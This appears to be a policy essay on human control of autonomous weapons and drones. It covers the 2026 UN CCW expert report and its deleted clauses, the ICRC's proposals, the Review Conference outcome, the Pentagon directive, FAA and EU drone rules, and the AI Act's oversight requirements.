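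Yu also reports that states removed a requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. The December draft asked for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. It did not require a review of each target, and an officer could make the assessment before launch. If this is the clause that states removed, the newspaper's description makes the old text seem stricter than it was.

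The Washington Post based its account of the last 15 hours on anonymous sources. They said the United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could follow. One source called it "a death of a thousand cuts". Austria's public statement the following week supports part of this account. In it, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

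### Arguments over the deleted clauses

Hostility to regulation does not explain all of the deletions. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the Chair explains why the clause on manufacture and transfer had to be deleted. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair thought "should" would be worse because it might turn an existing legal duty into a recommendation. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted it.

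The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects caused a deeper disagreement. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited", according to Hankyoreh 21. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require militaries to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States objected that the clause was redundant because another one already required these weapons to be used only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objections and simply reflected existing law.

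Israel has a point about the wording, since the best-known treaty rule on indiscriminate attacks refers to effects that "cannot be limited". But commanders also have to compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, and they can't do that for effects they can't anticipate. The American objection is more convincing about drafting than about practice. The deleted clause would have settled whether an unpredictable drone is lawful, but a general duty to obey the law leaves officers to work that out themselves.

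Russia, India and Israel said they did not know what "traceability" and "explainability" meant. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from systems that learn. Pakistan answered that it wanted predictability, but not absolute predictability.

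Pakistan's distinction is sensible. A state might require that a drone leave its permitted area in fewer than one flight in 1,000. That requirement is not absolute, and engineers could test whether a drone meets it, at least under the conditions they have anticipated.

The dispute about word order matters for machines that nobody can stop. A year earlier, Pakistan had explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible precautions. It had explained control as being able to act on those decisions, for instance by starting an attack, calling it off or changing its target. The word "human" can apply to both terms in "human judgement and control", but it clearly applies only to judgement in "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the first version,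 because the second could allow a machine to do the controlling.

An officer at the base who sets the interceptor's area, duration and targets exercises human control in Pakistan's sense, even if the software controls the last two seconds. Under the new word order, a state could claim that a run-time monitor counts as the control and that an officer's general decision to deploy the drone counts as the judgement. Türkiye went further and stated that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control over a weapon.

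### Which weapons the report covers

The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results without an operator intervening. In the legal analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warns that this definition could be very broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under the new wording, a distant sensor or a data-analysis program might count as part of a weapon because it can help find a target. States might then have to give it the same legal review as a weapon.

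The Chair stressed that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. This makes the description easier to apply, because an inspector doesn't need to know whether a pilot guided the drone on its last flight. On the same reading, an interceptor that normally destroys other drones would probably still count if it could kill a helicopter's crew.

The report does not count a weapon as autonomous if people have chosen its target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the software picks the individual tanks, the weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon with ordinary terminal guidance, for which a pilot marks the target, therefore seems not to count as autonomous.

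A group of targets that people selected can scatter before the weapon arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises this problem with the American rules, which use a similar phrase. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered to find cover. If they drove at 30 km/h, they could be anywhere within 10 km of where they were seen, an area of about 314 km². Drones that search this area for tanks are no longer attacking what a person selected, regardless of how the mission order is worded. A time limit on each selection would address this better than another definition.

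### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), wants a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) accepted the current draft as a basis for negotiations but called for two additions. It also urged states to keep the draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but states deleted that ban a few weeks later.

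One proposed addition would prohibit weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

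The other addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A drone programmed in the morning to attack that bus might hit civilians in the afternoon, whereas a tank is very likely to remain a military object all day. The ICRC treats the December draft's clause on "military objects" as an earlier form of this limit, but the clause was gone by July.

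These proposals suit decisions that nobody can review, because they bar software from choosing the targets whose status changes fastest. They would permit the interceptor drone, at least against missiles and other military drones. They would forbid a drone like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia from choosing propane tanks at a gas station, however accurately it recognised them. They would also forbid a search for any soldier in an area.

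The ICRC's proposed limits would not solve every problem. They would still allow software to attack a tank whose crew may be trying to surrender. A detector can also mistake a tractor for a tank. An army that regards attacks on infantry as the main use of small drones will not stop those attacks because of a working paper. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument for the freedom to spare a lawful target supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, but it also applies to people inside vehicles.

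### The November 2026 Review Conference

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft by the time the experts finished. A year earlier, 42 had signed a joint statement saying they were ready to do so. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

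The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria replied in effect that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that the United States had instead proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

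The conference ended with a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The new mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026). The title of law professor Ziegler's summary, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), describes the outcome fairly. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

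The Group's adoption of the limits in the table above therefore does not by itself make them legally binding. States that want a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but the major military powers might not join. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and several European states on Russia's border have recently left it. Russia argues that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

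### The Pentagon's directive

The US military's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The phrase does not require a person to control a weapon constantly, so an officer's decision to switch on an interceptor for ten minutes could be enough.

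A Defense Department official described the rule differently, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If the official meant that the operator must approve each attack, the official made the same error that Horowitz complains about.

Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get further instructions from an operator. This is stricter than the UN draft, which calls for limits but doesn't specify what the weapon should do on reaching one. The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) emphasised the limits on area and the ability to terminate engagements.

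Senior Pentagon officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" need no senior approval if they select only equipment as targets. The 2023 version extends this exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption makes sense for attacks that leave people no time to react. Limiting it to equipment rules out selecting people as targets, which raises the hardest moral questions, but still allows weapons to target crewed aircraft. In 2003, Patriot crews or their computers mistook aircraft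 for missiles, and the batteries killed three airmen. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and appropriate judgement.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to accelerate its use of AI, update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. The deadline was 3 September, but Yu wrote on 27 September that the Pentagon had not released the new version. Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would avoid endangering American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement.

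Yu also relays the Washington Post's observation that the existing directive resembles clauses that the United States helped to remove from the UN report. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can quickly change its own directive, grant itself a waiver and decide alone whether it has complied, but it can't do these things with a treaty. Still, the resemblance weakens the argument that such limits are unworkable, since American forces have had similar ones since 2012.

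Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with its manufacturer's chief executive, the operator still decides whether it attacks. That restraint is a choice about how to use the drone, which the army that owns it could reverse.

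### Civil drones beyond the pilot's sight

Aviation authorities face a milder version of the problem when a drone flies out of sight. Part 107, the main set of American rules for small drones, normally limits a pilot to one drone at a time and requires the pilot to keep it in view. Companies that want to fly drones beyond the pilot's view need a waiver or an exemption.

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a set of rules, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) flying below 400 feet. The drones would follow their routes automatically, and staff would direct them with simple commands instead of steering them by hand. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the company's flights, and "flight coordinators" would oversee the drones in the air. Automated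 services would keep planned routes apart, and drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft.

An executive order called for a final rule by early February 2026, but the FAA was still collecting comments that month, partly on how drones should detect and give way to aircraft. The proposal is not legally binding until a final rule takes effect.

Part 108 would move control from the person at the screen to the company that plans the flights and the manufacturer that declares its drone safe. That seems reasonable for parcel delivery. If a flight coordinator oversees 20 drones and they all need a decision at the same moment, the coordinator will not answer most of them in time, as happened to the operator with ten drones in the earlier example. A rule that relies on the coordinator's reactions would therefore provide little protection, and it should instead require evidence that the drones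 can operate safely without an answer.

European rules treat drone flights more strictly when the remote pilot cannot intervene, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. They call these flights autonomous, as distinct from automatic. Regulation 2019/947 prohibits autonomous flights in the open category, which covers the lowest-risk flights, and requires the pilot to be able to keep control unless the link fails. Riskier flights can receive permission after an assessment of who might be on the ground and which other aircraft might be nearby.

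European law sets detailed technical requirements for some standard flights over a controlled area on the ground. A drone in class C6, which may fly out of the pilot's sight, can travel at up to 50 m/s. It needs a programmable boundary that it will not cross and a way to end the flight that does not depend on the autopilot. This second system must force the drone down and prevent it from continuing under power. At 50 m/s, the drone would fly about 160 m in the 3.25 s assumed earlier for a supervisor's judgement and radio link, so the boundary has to be the main safeguard and the supervisor's ability to end the flight is a backup.

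The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning sorts applications into three levels. At level 1, software assists a person. At level 2, it works with a person who still oversees or shares its decisions. At level 3, it decides and acts with little or no human supervision. The guidance contains detailed objectives for the first two levels and leaves level 3 for later. A learned system that avoids other aircraft faster than anyone can react would probably belong to level 3, so the guidance does not yet give its engineers detailed objectives.

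### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

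The law requires measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output. It is much stricter when software identifies someone remotely from features such as the face. Two competent people must then generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This works because police can usually wait a few minutes, but it would be impossible with a drone that is about to hit a tree.

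The requirement for a safe state is useful for fast machines because it covers what happens after someone presses the stop button. Switching off a drone's motors is safe on the ground but not at a height of 60 m. However, a manufacturer could fit an excellent stop function and still leave the operator only 0.75 s to decide whether to use it. Article 14 does not specify how much time effective oversight requires.

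This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses the law lists as high-risk, such as border control and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of regulated products.

The AI Act leaves the design of unmanned aircraft to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply directly to the software that keeps a drone in the air. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for such software. A separate program that identifies people in a drone's pictures could still fall under Article 14.

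The Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same tracking software to a rescue service and an army therefore has to meet the Act's requirements only for the rescue service. The Act does not protect people who face an autonomous weapon, though engineers could borrow its test of a safe state.

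### What an inspector could check

A requirement protects people better if someone other than the operator can check whether the operator has met it. The table shows how fully an independent inspector could check each requirement, given access to the machine, its software and its records.

| Requirement | Source | What the inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and engagements | UN draft of 2025 | Whether the limits are set and whether they hold in a test |
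| Independent way to end a flight | European drone rules | Whether it works with the autopilot switched off |
| Stop function with a safe state | AI Act | What happens after the order and how long it takes |
| No target profile that represents people | ICRC | Which targets the software lists, but not everyone it might mistake for one |
| Senior approval | Pentagon directive | Who signed and what evidence they had |
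| Effects that people can anticipate | UN draft of 2025 | Whether forecasts matched results under tested conditions |
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | How many planted errors the supervisors catch |
| Appropriate or context-appropriate judgement | Pentagon directive, UN draft of 2025 | Whether somebody recorded a judgement, but hardly whether it was a good one |

The easiest requirements to check concern quantities that software can measure. The deleted limit on engagements was one of them, since an inspector could set it to three, present four simulated targets and see whether the weapon stops after the third. The phrase "control and human judgement", which stayed in the text, is the hardest to check, and states probably agreed on it because it commits them to so little.

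The CCW has no inspectorate to check weapons, and no army is likely to show a rival its targeting software. A successful inspection would also go out of date quickly, because an operator can change a ten-minute limit to ten hours the same day. Civil authorities are in a better position, since they can demand records, repeat tests and withdraw permission to fly.

With little effort, armies could make drone strikes easier to investigate. Before each launch, the unit could record the software version, the permitted targets, the area, the duration and the name of the officer who approved them. The record would stay at the launch site, so it would survive if the drone were destroyed. After a strike on a school, investigators could then tell whether the drone had exceeded its limits or an officer had set them badly, which they can't learn from wreckage alone.

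Diplomats could make vague treaty language easier to check without setting a single time limit for every weapon. A ten-minute authorisation may be too long above a street and needlessly short above an empty sea, so they have good reason not to write one figure into a treaty. They could instead require each state to set a maximum time for each weapon and setting, record it before use, and explain afterwards any attack that exceeded it. A state could still choose a time that is too long, but it would have to name an officer who approved it.
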